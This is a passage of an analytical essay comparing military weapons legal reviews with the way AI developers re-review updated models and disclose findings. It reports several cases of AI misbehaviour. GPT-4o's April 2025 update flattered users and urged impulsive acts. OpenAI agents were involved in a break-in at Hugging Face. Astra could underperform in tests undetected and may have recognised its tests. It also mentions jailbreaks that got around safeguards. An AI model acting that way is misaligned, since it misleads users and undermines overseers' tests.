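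Whether a new review is needed also depends on what the weapon learns. A reviewer could approve in advance any learning that makes the weapon better at recognising civilians, but would have to forbid learning that relaxes one of the weapon's restrictions or examine the result before the weapon fired again.

Even with good limits, lawyers and engineers would have to reach the weapons during a war to review them. If each of 200 vehicles learned from its own experience, the army would have 200 slightly different weapons to review. It could instead collect what the vehicles had recorded, train one new version at headquarters, test it and send it to all of them. The vehicles would adapt more slowly, but the reviewers would have only one version to review.

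Developers of frontier models generally work in this second way. They may use data from customers' conversations to train the next version, but the released model's weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. So for most models, the harder question is how to treat the replacements.

### Tyres on tanks

Updates can also be needed too quickly for reviewers to keep up. At a symposium on the law of future warfare in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets. The weapon then needs a software update. McKee and Colclough write that such an update may have to come within hours, since the enemy will soon try another disguise. They point to Ukraine, where an innovation by one side quickly leads to one by the other. The US Army sends weapons reviews to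 a central office, which McKee and Colclough call "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up.

This update is a borderline case for a new review. The weapon is still meant to destroy tanks, but engineers have retrained it to classify a large vehicle covered in tyres as a tank, and it may now fire at a lorry delivering tyres to a garage. The British rule would require a review, because the weapon can now recognise something it couldn't before. Under the American rule, the answer depends on whether the update substantially changes the weapon's anticipated effects, and the army can't know that until someone tests the weapon on lorries. McKee and Colclough want the army to define more strictly when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics calls for a review.

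They also propose three ways to speed up the reviews. They expect these to keep the advantages of the present system, but each seems to have a drawback.

| Proposal | How it would work | What the army would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary review by unit lawyers | The unit's own lawyer gives a first opinion, and final approval moves up the legal chain as the weapon matures | Technical expertise, and some distance from the commander who wants the update |
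| Delegation to theatre commanders | Commanders and legal staff in the region of the fighting handle certain kinds of review, perhaps after headquarters has reviewed the basic system | A single standard for the whole army, and a decision by someone who doesn't need the weapon that day |
| A fast-track board | A board at the central office sets priorities and speeds up critical cases, with AI software helping to sort them | Speed for cases that the board puts lower down, and some human attention to each case |

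The main objection to relying on unit lawyers is the loss of expertise. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field, even with their legal advisers, would always have the technical knowledge to review an AI weapon or access to people who do. A lawyer at the front can explain what the law requires of an attack on a tank, but probably can't tell whether a retrained system will avoid hitting a lorry. However, most of the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review.

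Delegating to theatre commanders looks more promising, if headquarters uses its first review to decide what the theatre may change. Headquarters could allow retraining on new disguises if the updated weapon passed a standard test with pictures of civilian vehicles, including some loaded with tyres. Engineers could prepare the test in peacetime and run it quickly, and the lawyer in the theatre would only have to check the result. An update that failed would go to the central office, and the army would have to accept the delay even in the middle of a battle, because otherwise the condition would be meaningless.

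The fast-track board would leave the decision with specialists far from the fighting. But it would still be a central office, so if units on every front sent urgent requests on the same day, some would have to wait. The UK Ministry of Defence's oral reviews of urgent changes also leave the decision with specialists.

### When the EU treats a changed model as new

A developer can sell two versions of one model under different names, or change a model considerably and keep the name, so a product's name does not show how much of the model is new. The EU's rules on model changes differ according to who makes the change.

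The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the stage that gives the model its general abilities. They count it as the same model after any further work by the developer, before or after release, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data.

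The Commission concludes from this that developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, which continues after an update. It expects them to combine continuous measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. This approach is closer to Australia's for autonomous weapons than to Buchan's.

Under a different rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this test never applies to the original developer.

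For example, if a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, a customer would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it before becoming a provider. If the customer can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most advanced models that threshold is 10²⁵, so the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A customer that crosses the limit with one of these models has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee what such a large modification will do.

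The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents this high threshold as a way to let most businesses build on existing models without heavy duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A company could teach a model to answer questions it used to refuse by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples. This would take only a tiny fraction of the original computing power, far below the one-third threshold. The Commission treats that threshold as only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential for large-scale harm). That criterion is much closer to the tests for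 weapons.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a threshold for computing power and adding a structured check of whether the modification creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. They also want the developer to test the original model under general conditions and the customer to test the modified version in the setting where it will be used. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, investigators can later give both versions the same request to see whose work caused a fault.

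### What developers promise to check again

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has more detailed rules for developers who update their own models. Before release, a developer that has signed the Code writes a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report also has to list foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, for example if:

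- one of the listed conditions has come about;
- further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer have materially changed what the model can do;
- customers use the model in materially different ways, or other software now incorporates it;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- researchers have developed much better tests, or have found reasons to distrust the old ones.

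If the developer deliberately changes a model in one of these ways, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. It must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities have not changed.

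In substance, this is a material-change test with a schedule added. The list of conditions is the most useful part, because the developer has to write it before knowing which answer will be convenient. The mention of "similar" models also broadens the test considerably. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a signatory with a model much like OpenAI's could have had grounds to re-examine its own model, even if its own agents had done nothing wrong. But Samwald and colleagues let the developer make the initial judgment of whether a change is material, so the Code shares the main weakness of Buchan's test.

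Developers have also put triggers for new reviews in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer apply. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. OpenAI can detect such a gain only by measuring it, so the rule requires at least a quick test of updates that seem unimportant.

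Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic fully assessed a model once its "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power. The six-month rule covered the series of small changes that the weapons tests miss, though a model can change a lot in six months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

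### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass its review and still go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

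OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

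The company had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

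OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It released the update because of the metrics, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

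OpenAI did review the update, so a rule about when to review would not have prevented this. The company failed in what it tested for and how it weighed the results. But the case is still a problem for any test that depends on a material change. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. An adjustment to a chatbot's personality looks much like Buchan's lighter drone, because the product does the same job as before. A developer applying his test in good faith could have skipped the review.

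No one could have predicted the result from the list of changes either, because the problem seems to have come from their combination. A developer therefore has to test the finished version before it can say whether the update is minor. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. It also promised to explain subtle updates to users.

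OpenAI could replace the model for everyone in about a day because it ran on the company's own computers. A developer that lets people download a model's weights cannot replace the copies they have downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to review each version before release.

### New software around the same model

A model's performance can also change while its weights stay the same. Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model, and several at the lower end, such as rewriting its prompts or connecting it to a company's documents, don't alter the model. For example, a model might solve 60 out of 100 difficult puzzles, then solve 90 without any retraining after engineers write software that helps it keep track of what it has already tried.

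Better software might make much less difference to a dangerous task, such as a cyberattack, but the developer can't assume that without testing. Someone comparing the model with its rivals might use the lower score, from basic software, if every model ran on the same software. A risk reviewer needs the higher score, from better software, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. If a developer tests a model with basic software and later releases better software, it has reviewed a weaker product than the one its customers receive.

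The one-third test would not catch such a change. Writing new supporting software requires no training, so a company that did this for someone else's model would not become the provider of a new model under that test, however capable the result. The Code of Practice is better on this point because its signatories recognise that a risk assessment should cover the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

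The UK Ministry of Defence requires a legal review of sighting equipment, which is not itself a weapon but can make an existing weapon more effective. By the same logic, a developer should review a new tool or better supporting software for a model, even if the model itself has already passed review.

### Trigger rules that could carry over

The British rule would suit AI developers best as a first filter. They would briefly check any change in a model's use or capability, and fully assess only the serious changes. For most updates, the check could consist of automatic tests on the finished version, including its tools and safeguards, followed by a short record like a British non-review. This would cost more than Buchan's approach, but automatic tests are cheap compared with training. The GPT-4o case suggests adding a few hours of expert testing and giving the experts the authority to delay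 the release.

A developer could also adopt the American principle that a modification can cancel an earlier approval. The system card would then specify which weights the company had approved, with which safeguards and tools, with how much computing power for each answer, and for which users. If a product team gave the model access to customers' bank accounts and the card did not cover such access, the approval would lapse until someone had reviewed the change, even if the model kept its name.

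A new review for every added tool would be slow, so reviewers could approve a range of future changes in advance, an idea from the debate on weapons that learn. They might let the product team add tools that only read public information, but require a new review for tools that spend money or run code. The Code already contains part of this idea, since signatories describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and allow a safety margin for improvements made after the assessment.

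Developers should have more freedom to make quick changes that tighten a restriction. OpenAI's late-night change to GPT-4o's instructions was an emergency measure of this kind, and waiting for a full review would have left users with the faulty version for longer. The developer should still check such a fix afterwards because it can have side effects, just as a weapon retrained to recognise disguised tanks might start firing at lorries. A change that loosens a safeguard is rarely so urgent, so the review can come first.

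Delegation to commanders is harder to justify outside a war. The nearest equivalent in a company would be letting the team that sells a product approve changes to it, and that team has a strong interest in saying yes. Delay is also less harmful, since a company that waits a week for an update usually loses some revenue or a few customers, while soldiers who wait may die. Developers could reserve delegated review for emergencies, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, and keep it within limits that the central reviewers had set beforehand.

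Buchan's rule about changes in the law could also apply to changes in a safety framework. Meta's second framework, for instance, has a lower threshold than its first for classifying a model as dangerous. A model that passed under the old wording might fail under the new, so a developer that tightens its thresholds should re-review the models it still offers. If it has already published a model's weights, it can use the new review to warn people about the danger, but it can't take the model back.

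## What is kept secret, and what outsiders can check

Good rules on who reviews a weapon or an AI model, and when, do little to reassure outsiders who can't tell whether anyone followed them. A state can disclose that it has a review procedure, how the procedure works, or what its reviewers found about a particular weapon. States that disclose anything usually describe their procedures but not their findings. AI developers also publish findings, in their system cards, but readers can't check much of the evidence.

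### What the treaty requires states to disclose

Article 36 contains nothing about disclosure, but Article 84 of the same Protocol requires parties to send one another "the laws and regulations which they may adopt to ensure its application". The ICRC concludes that a state would therefore have to share its review procedure with other parties. It finds no duty to publish a review's conclusion or to share it with other governments.

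Article 84 leaves a defence ministry some room to refuse to share its rules for weapons reviews. Of the six states whose rules the ICRC had in 2006, Sweden had set up its reviews by government ordinance and the other five by internal instructions, directives or orders. A ministry could argue that such an internal document is neither a law nor a regulation. The ICRC's reading, that Article 84 covers these documents too, makes more sense, because otherwise a state could escape the duty by choosing a less formal kind of document. Even on that reading, only other parties to the Protocol have a right to ask, so a journalist or campaign group has to rely on national law.

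The ICRC leaves each state to decide who may see the findings of its weapons reviews, though it suggests reasons to share them. One is that every state must ensure respect for international humanitarian law. This matters most when a reviewer finds that using a weapon would break that law, because another army may be about to buy the same weapon.

### What states have published

Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled the review procedures of nine states, partly to let governments show their commitment to the law and partly to give other states something to copy. The UK Ministry of Defence had already published its own account in 2016. Australia's defence department has a guide dated April 2024, which Buchan cites from the Legal Review Portal website. The guide includes wording for a verdict that using a weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". It shows readers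 what an approval might look like, but not what the approval of any particular weapon contained.

Outsiders can learn a little more through freedom of information laws. In one release, the Australian Department of Defence disclosed an internal rule that staff must involve its lawyers at every formal decision point for a new or materially modified weapon. Contractors must do the same if their contracts require it, and the weapon must undergo legal review before it enters service. The department marked the deleted parts of these pages as irrelevant to the request, not as secret. The release shows that the rule exists, but someone would have to ask about a particular weapon to find out whether staff had followed it.

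Whether such a request would succeed depends on the country. Six of the states in the SIPRI compendium described who may read their reviews:

| State | Who may read a review |
| --- | --- |
| Belgium | Officials who need to know, although the records are not classified |
| Germany | Depends on the case, under German law |
| Netherlands | Government employees who need to know |
| New Zealand | Officials, and possibly members of the public who ask under the Official Information Act |
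| Sweden | Anyone may request decisions and other documents that are not classified |
| United States | Generally the office that wrote the review, though its lawyers often share it with other military lawyers |

Accounts of US practice conflict. In its 2006 Guide, the ICRC cited Hays Parks, an American specialist in weapons law, for the claim that most US reviews were unclassified and open to requests from the public. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that the Department of Defense classifies the records because they contain secret information and manufacturers' proprietary data. The practice may have changed, or one description may be too broad.

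According to the Dutch entry, the commission has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and all its other opinions included some condition or restriction. Outsiders can see from this that Dutch reviewers do not approve weapons automatically, and the commission did not have to describe any weapon to show it.

Dutch reviewers warn the armed service early if they expect to refuse a weapon, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A summary that counted only formal rejections would therefore miss some of the weapons the reviewers had stopped.

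### Why states keep their findings secret

Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for conducting reviews in secret. One such reason applies to his example of the driverless vehicle with a machine gun. If the army published the reviewer's conditions, an enemy would learn when the vehicle works badly and could attack then.

That reason for secrecy is much weaker for a rifle round, which an enemy can pick up from the battlefield and cut open. The ICRC expects a state's decision on whether to publish a review to depend partly on whether the weapon itself is confidential. A state could therefore publish its reviews of publicly known weapons and withhold the rest.

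According to Buchan, secrecy leaves some reviews more intensive than others and leads sceptics to doubt that states carry them out rigorously, or at all. Secrecy could make reviews uneven because a lawyer who writes two pages on a complicated missile will probably never hear from a foreign colleague who wrote two hundred on a similar one. Buchan considers these concerns particularly serious for AI systems that can attack targets on their own.

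Publishing weapons reviews could make some of them worse. A lawyer who expects an enemy or a newspaper to read the review may leave out the most worrying test result. In *Reviewing Legal Weapons Reviews* (EJIL: Talk!, 2020), Kotlik accepts that confidentiality can help, since it lets a state review a sensitive weapon without endangering national security.

### Kotlik's argument and France's proposal

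Kotlik nevertheless argues that outsiders can't verify compliance without more information. He treats Article 36 as a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state may choose how to conduct its reviews but must make its best efforts. In his view, a state breaks this duty if:

- it has no review procedure, or doesn't use the one it has;
- it leaves out a relevant stage of the weapon's development;
- it ignores available information about the weapon's foreseen use;
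- it ignores rules of international law that bind it.

If a state fails in one of these ways, Kotlik considers its study or development of the weapon a breach of international law. The state could therefore be in breach even if the weapon later turned out to be lawful.

A published procedure would expose some of these failures. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that American reviewers do not usually consider human rights law, and a critic can challenge that policy without seeing any reviews. The procedure also shows when reviews are due, but not whether the lawyers reviewed a particular missile at each stage or overlooked a test in which it missed its target. Kotlik calls this a more complex challenge, because states often classify the content and outcome of their reviews.

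France made a similar proposal in 2020. According to Buchan, it recommended that states exchange information on their review procedures and define best practices together to build confidence in one another. Kotlik mentions a working paper in which Argentina went further, suggesting that exchanges could lead to standard procedures for all states. Kotlik was only cautiously optimistic, since most states remained reluctant. A UN group of experts had recognised the benefits of sharing in a 2019 draft report, but said that sharing should be subject to national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

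Some governments have since exchanged information about their reviews. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) describes a meeting in Sydney in April 2024, the second of its kind, where government experts spent the first day explaining their national practices. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. A third meeting followed in March 2025. Attendees at a United Nations event also described legal reviews as a way of building confidence, according to UNODA's summary, *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing*.

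These meetings probably help the states that attend. But Wolf and colleagues describe the participants as like-minded, and confidence is most useful between states that distrust each other. Kotlik had named Russia and China among the countries whose procedures were unknown, and neither is listed among the states at the 2024 meeting.

By 2016, states' calls for transparency had also concentrated on procedures and national capacities. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) noted an ICRC suggestion that states share how they had made existing weapons with autonomous functions comply with the law. This would give outsiders more to check. A navy might keep the range of its missiles secret but explain how its lawyers dealt with the risk that an automatic defence gun would fire at an airliner. Lawyers elsewhere could then judge whether the reasoning was sound.

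### Checking OpenAI's claims about Astra

A system card gives a verdict on a named product and the test results behind it, which most states withhold about their weapons reviews. Outsiders can verify only part of this information. OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, published around the model's release in September 2026, are a good example because they contain both favourable and unfavourable findings.

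| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check | What rests on OpenAI's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Whether the reported results fit the published definition | The results |
| Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | Little, without access to the model's full cyber abilities | The score and the test conditions |
| Astra found and used two unknown flaws in the V8 engine | Google's engineers could confirm the flaws if they had the details | How much help Astra had |
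| Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards | How the released product responds to an outsider's own attempts | The percentage, and how hard the testers tried |
| Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in a test with very hard or impossible tasks | Almost nothing, because the test removed the usual cyber safeguards | The result, and whether Astra recognised the test |
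| Astra caused about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work | Almost nothing, because the tasks were internal | The count, and what OpenAI treated as serious |
| The safeguards reduce the risk enough for release | Whether OpenAI's reasons are consistent | How OpenAI weighed the evidence |

Outsiders can check the product's behaviour better than its abilities. Anyone with an account can try to talk Astra into helping with a cyberattack, and many people presumably will. But repeating the tests of what Astra can do without safeguards requires a version that OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI was sensible to limit who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities early on, but the limit also prevented most people from checking the finding that justified it.

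The final judgement is the hardest to check, because OpenAI's standard for adequate safeguards has no numerical threshold. Two readers could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released the model.

OpenAI's unfavourable findings about Astra deserve more trust than its favourable ones. No customer can confirm the finding that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. It has an obvious reason to prefer a score of 0% on attempted break-ins, so outsiders should want someone else to repeat that test.

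### What developers leave out

Developers also remove material before they publish. Meta leaves out trade secrets, and Anthropic cut five passages from a public risk report but let METR read them. Letting an outsider read the removed text is better than simply deleting it, because the outsider can tell the public whether it changes the conclusion. The public still has to trust METR, but METR, unlike Anthropic, did not build the model.

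Each developer decides what to report, so comparing companies is difficult. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed companies about their safety practices. The survey has the same limitation as the SIPRI compendium, because both rely on organisations' descriptions of their own work. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, so readers should separate the companies' answers from the institute's own judgements.

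### Security, misuse and trade secrets

The reasons states and developers give for withholding information overlap a good deal. States cite national security, while developers cite misuse, the security of their systems and trade secrets. But a list of jailbreaks that work on a model is dangerous for the same reason as a report on when a weapon's sensors fail, since both would show an attacker what to do. Trade secrets also matter in weapons reviews. The Dutch and American authorities both gave manufacturers' proprietary information as a reason for restricting access.

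Weapons reviews and AI reviews differ in who can see the secret information. A missile manufacturer may keep its designs from the public, but a reviewer in the defence ministry can ask to see them and advise against the purchase if the company refuses. An AI developer reviews its own model and decides which of its information is secret. It could remove an embarrassing test result from the system card as commercially sensitive, and readers could not tell. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits this risk, because METR can publicly object to a deletion.

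None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. An attacker could use the exact questions used to test a model on biological weapons, but would gain nothing from knowing that the test took place on 3 August, that it covered the version now on sale and that an outside biologist designed it. A state may have good grounds to hide even the date of a weapon's review, because the date could reveal that a secret weapon exists, but that reason doesn't apply to a model that its developer advertises to the public.

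A company has a better case for secrecy about a model that it uses only internally, because rivals might learn something from a list of unreleased models and their test dates. Yet an internal model may be more dangerous than the released ones, and outsiders who don't know it exists can't ask whether anyone reviewed it.

### Could an outsider detect a skipped or mistaken review?

Suppose an army buys a new grenade launcher without a legal review. In Sweden, a suspicious citizen could ask for the review decision. If the authorities replied that they had no such document, that would be strong evidence that they had skipped the review, but if they replied that it was classified, the citizen still wouldn't know whether they had. In New Zealand, a missing file might prove little, because as of 2017 the defence force had kept an internal record of its reviews for only about a decade. Where only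 officials may read reviews, an outsider would probably need a leak or an admission to learn that one was skipped. Switzerland made a general admission when it told SIPRI that it had not reviewed weapons systematically before 2007.

A mistaken review is also hard to identify, even when outsiders can see the weapon's effects. If the launcher scatters fragments through a market, human rights investigators can examine the wounds and the wreckage and conclude that its use there was unlawful. But they would not know whether the lawyers had missed the danger, had forbidden use near civilians and been ignored by a commander, or had never reviewed the weapon. Each failure needs a different remedy, so the investigators could not tell the government which one to apply.

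A skipped review is easier to spot when a developer releases a major new model. Customers expect a system card, and journalists would notice and ask questions if it were missing. A published card doesn't prove that the review was careful.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company reviewed an update before releasing it. OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but users would have seen the same behaviour without a review.

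Outsiders can check even less about internal models. The public learned about OpenAI's Internal Model 1 from the break-in at Hugging Face, and the published investigations revealed warning signs that no customer could have seen. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own computers, outsiders might never have heard of the model, let alone of a weakness in its review.

When a developer reaches a wrong answer about a released model, outsiders can test the model before anyone is hurt, as the company that got around Fable 5's safeguards did. Weapons investigators lack this advantage because nobody outside an army can test its new missile to see whether the reviewers were right.

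This works much better for safeguards than for dangerous abilities. Checking whether a model could replace leading experts in developing a novel weapon would take rare specialists, a lot of time and probably a version of the model without safeguards.

Outsiders are more likely to catch an AI developer than a defence ministry, but mainly when the model is public and the fault shows in its answers. Under either system, the public has no reliable way to find out that a secret weapon or model was never reviewed.

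### Telling a regulator in confidence

A developer could give a regulator the full review, including the successful jailbreaks and the biology questions, and publish a shorter version. The public would see the date, the model version, the verdict, the conditions and the names of the people who approved it. This would remove most objections based on misuse and trade secrets, provided the regulator could protect what it received.

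Weapons reviewers already share some findings in confidence. Sweden's delegation reports to the government every year, and Norway's committee reports to the Chief of Defence. American military lawyers often show their reviews to colleagues in other services and ask whether they agree. When the United States exports a weapon, it can give the buyer some information from the review. In each case, someone other than the original reviewer can look for mistakes without the weapon's weaknesses becoming public.

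No state has a regulator above it to receive its weapons reviews, but AI developers are subject to national governments. Companies in other industries routinely give regulators information they keep from competitors.

The timing of the review would matter as much as its content. If the developer had to file before release, it could not write a more cautious version after something went wrong, and investigators could compare what the company knew with what it did. Internal models might never be released, so the developer could file before a large training run or a dangerous test. The regulator would then have a list of models the public didn't know about, and could ask why one of them had no review.

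The public would still have to trust the regulator. An agency might have too few staff to read the documents it receives, or it might keep quiet about what it reads to protect a national champion. The Dutch disclosure suggests a partial remedy. A regulator could publish how many reviews it received, how many it sent back, how many models it approved only with conditions, and how often a developer withdrew a model before a formal refusal. If it received forty reviews every year and never questioned one, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that anyone was reading them.

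## How many states and developers carry out reviews

No international body keeps a list of the states that review their weapons. The existing counts come from lawyers, researchers and campaigners, who had to rely on what governments published or told them. AI developers are easier to count, because the companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks.

### Counts of reviewing states

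| Date | Count | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 9 of 166 parties | Formal, full-time review programmes |
| 2006 | 9 states | States that had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a procedure |
| 2016 | Fewer than 30 states | Known national procedures |
| 2019 | Fewer than 20 states | States known to carry out reviews |
| About 2021 | At least 20 states | States that have a procedure or officially say they do |

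The two counts of nine probably overlap. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* lists the nine states that had confirmed their procedures to the ICRC. One of them, the United States, is not a party to the Protocol. If the 2005 count refers to the same nine, only eight of the 166 parties had a programme.

The 2016 figure comes from the campaign group Article 36. The 2019 figure comes from an article in The Strategist by Patrick Griffiths, *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), which doesn't explain how he arrived at it. Buchan still cited that figure in 2026. Both figures are only upper limits, so the lower one doesn't mean that states had stopped reviewing weapons. Other estimates from those years, including one in a 2018 Argentine working paper, ranged from 15 to 20.

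Jevglevskaja's own count is the most useful because she names the states and gives her evidence for each. Her book cites works published as late as 2021.

| Evidence | States |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmation to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Jevglevskaja's interviews with the reviewing authorities | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
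| Statements in talks on explosives left behind after wars | Argentina, Denmark, Mexico |
| Statements in talks on autonomous weapons | Finland, Israel, Italy, Russia |

Two of these 20 states, Israel and the United States, are not parties. The other 18 make up about 10% of the 174 parties that Jevglevskaja counted.

The evidence is weaker for some states than for others. Denmark published its regulation in 2018, and Israel has described its approach in public. But Argentina, Finland, Italy, Mexico and Russia are on the list because they said that they respected or complied with Article 36, and a government that had joined the Protocol would be unlikely to say otherwise. Without those five, the total falls to 15. Griffiths's "fewer than 20" and Jevglevskaja's "at least 20" could both be right, depending on whether a government's statement that it complies is enough to count it.

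No later total seems to exist. Wolf and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the practice "remains far from universal". Singapore, which is neither a party nor on Jevglevskaja's list, sent experts to the Sydney meeting they describe, but attendance doesn't show that a state reviews its weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises presentations on national practice from the next meeting, and such presentations can add new states to the count.

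### Why the true number is probably higher

These figures count only the review procedures that outsiders know about. In 2016, the UK Ministry of Defence observed that states had published little about how they review weapons. Denmark told other governments in August 2005 that it respected Article 36, but it was not among the nine states the ICRC counted the following year. Israel first explained its reviews in public in 2016. Part of the rise from nine states to 20 therefore reflects greater disclosure, but nobody can tell how much.

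A count of formal programmes also misses states that review weapons informally. Buchan argues that Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee, and that a state may set one up for a single case or leave the review to one official. If a small defence ministry asks its only lawyer to check a new grenade launcher, it may have met its duty without creating anything for a researcher to find. (The ICRC, which thinks the treaty requires a standing procedure, would object.)

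Many parties also buy few weapons. A state with a few hundred soldiers might go years without buying a new type, and so have nothing to review. The 20 states on Jevglevskaja's list include several of the world's largest arms producers, so the share of weapons that at least one government has reviewed is probably well above 10%. But a buyer still has to carry out its own review.

The count can also overstate how much review takes place, because a state may have a procedure and seldom use it. Twenty is a reasonable minimum for the number of states that have or claim a procedure, but it does not indicate how many weapons those states have reviewed.

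### Why so few states are known to review weapons

The published accounts of weapons reviews come mostly from states that carry them out, so the reasons other states don't are partly guesswork.

One likely reason is that nobody checks. The campaign group Article 36 points out that no international mechanism oversees compliance, and a state faces no automatic penalty for ignoring the duty. On the ICRC's reading, a state has to describe its review procedure only if another party asks. A single government could therefore ask all the other parties and publish their replies, which would take little effort and produce a better count than any of those above. But the lack of monitoring can't be the whole explanation, since it applies to Sweden and New Zealand too, and they do review their weapons.

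Another reason is cost. Griffiths writes that reviewers need evidence of how a weapon performs and how it affects health and the environment, and that reviews cost more as weapons become more sophisticated. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) consulted governments and experts in several regions about autonomous weapons. Its *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (2025) concludes that testing these weapons thoroughly will require substantial staff, technical facilities and money.

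This explanation is convincing for an autonomous drone but much less so for a rifle. One lawyer, McClelland, reviewed all of the British Army's equipment, though he could call on government scientists. A poorer state could also pass some of the work to the seller. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations suggested writing the requirements of international humanitarian law into calls for tenders, so that bidders would have to show how their products met them. The state would still need someone able to judge whether the bidders had shown this.

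Jevglevskaja mentions the possibility that many states that import their weapons rely on the exporter's review. A government that buys a missile from Sweden might assume that the Swedish delegation has already checked that it is lawful. Or it might believe that Article 36 applies only to states that invent weapons, although the article expressly covers acquisition. Either assumption would help explain why arms producers are so prominent among the known reviewers. But arms producers also tend to be richer and to employ more military lawyers, so cost could explain the same pattern.

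Jevglevskaja reports that India has taken a sceptical or negative view of Article 36 reviews in general, while Brazil and China have doubted their value for autonomous weapons. Neither cost nor reliance on exporters explains the position of these large states, which make their own weapons. At a UN meeting in 2016, some delegations said that national reviews had limited value without common international standards. Jevglevskaja takes this scepticism as further evidence that few states carry out reviews.

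That inference is weak for China and Brazil. A state can review its weapons and still think that reviews are the wrong answer to autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 holds a similar view, since it wants more states to review weapons and also wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control. India's objection is better evidence because it is broader, but India has not joined the Protocol and so has no treaty duty to review weapons.

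The most plausible reasons why small importing states don't review new weapons are cost and reliance on exporters. For some larger states, doubt about whether reviews are useful is a more plausible reason. The lack of monitoring probably matters in both cases, because governments can continue without reviews and not have to explain why.

### The United States and Israel

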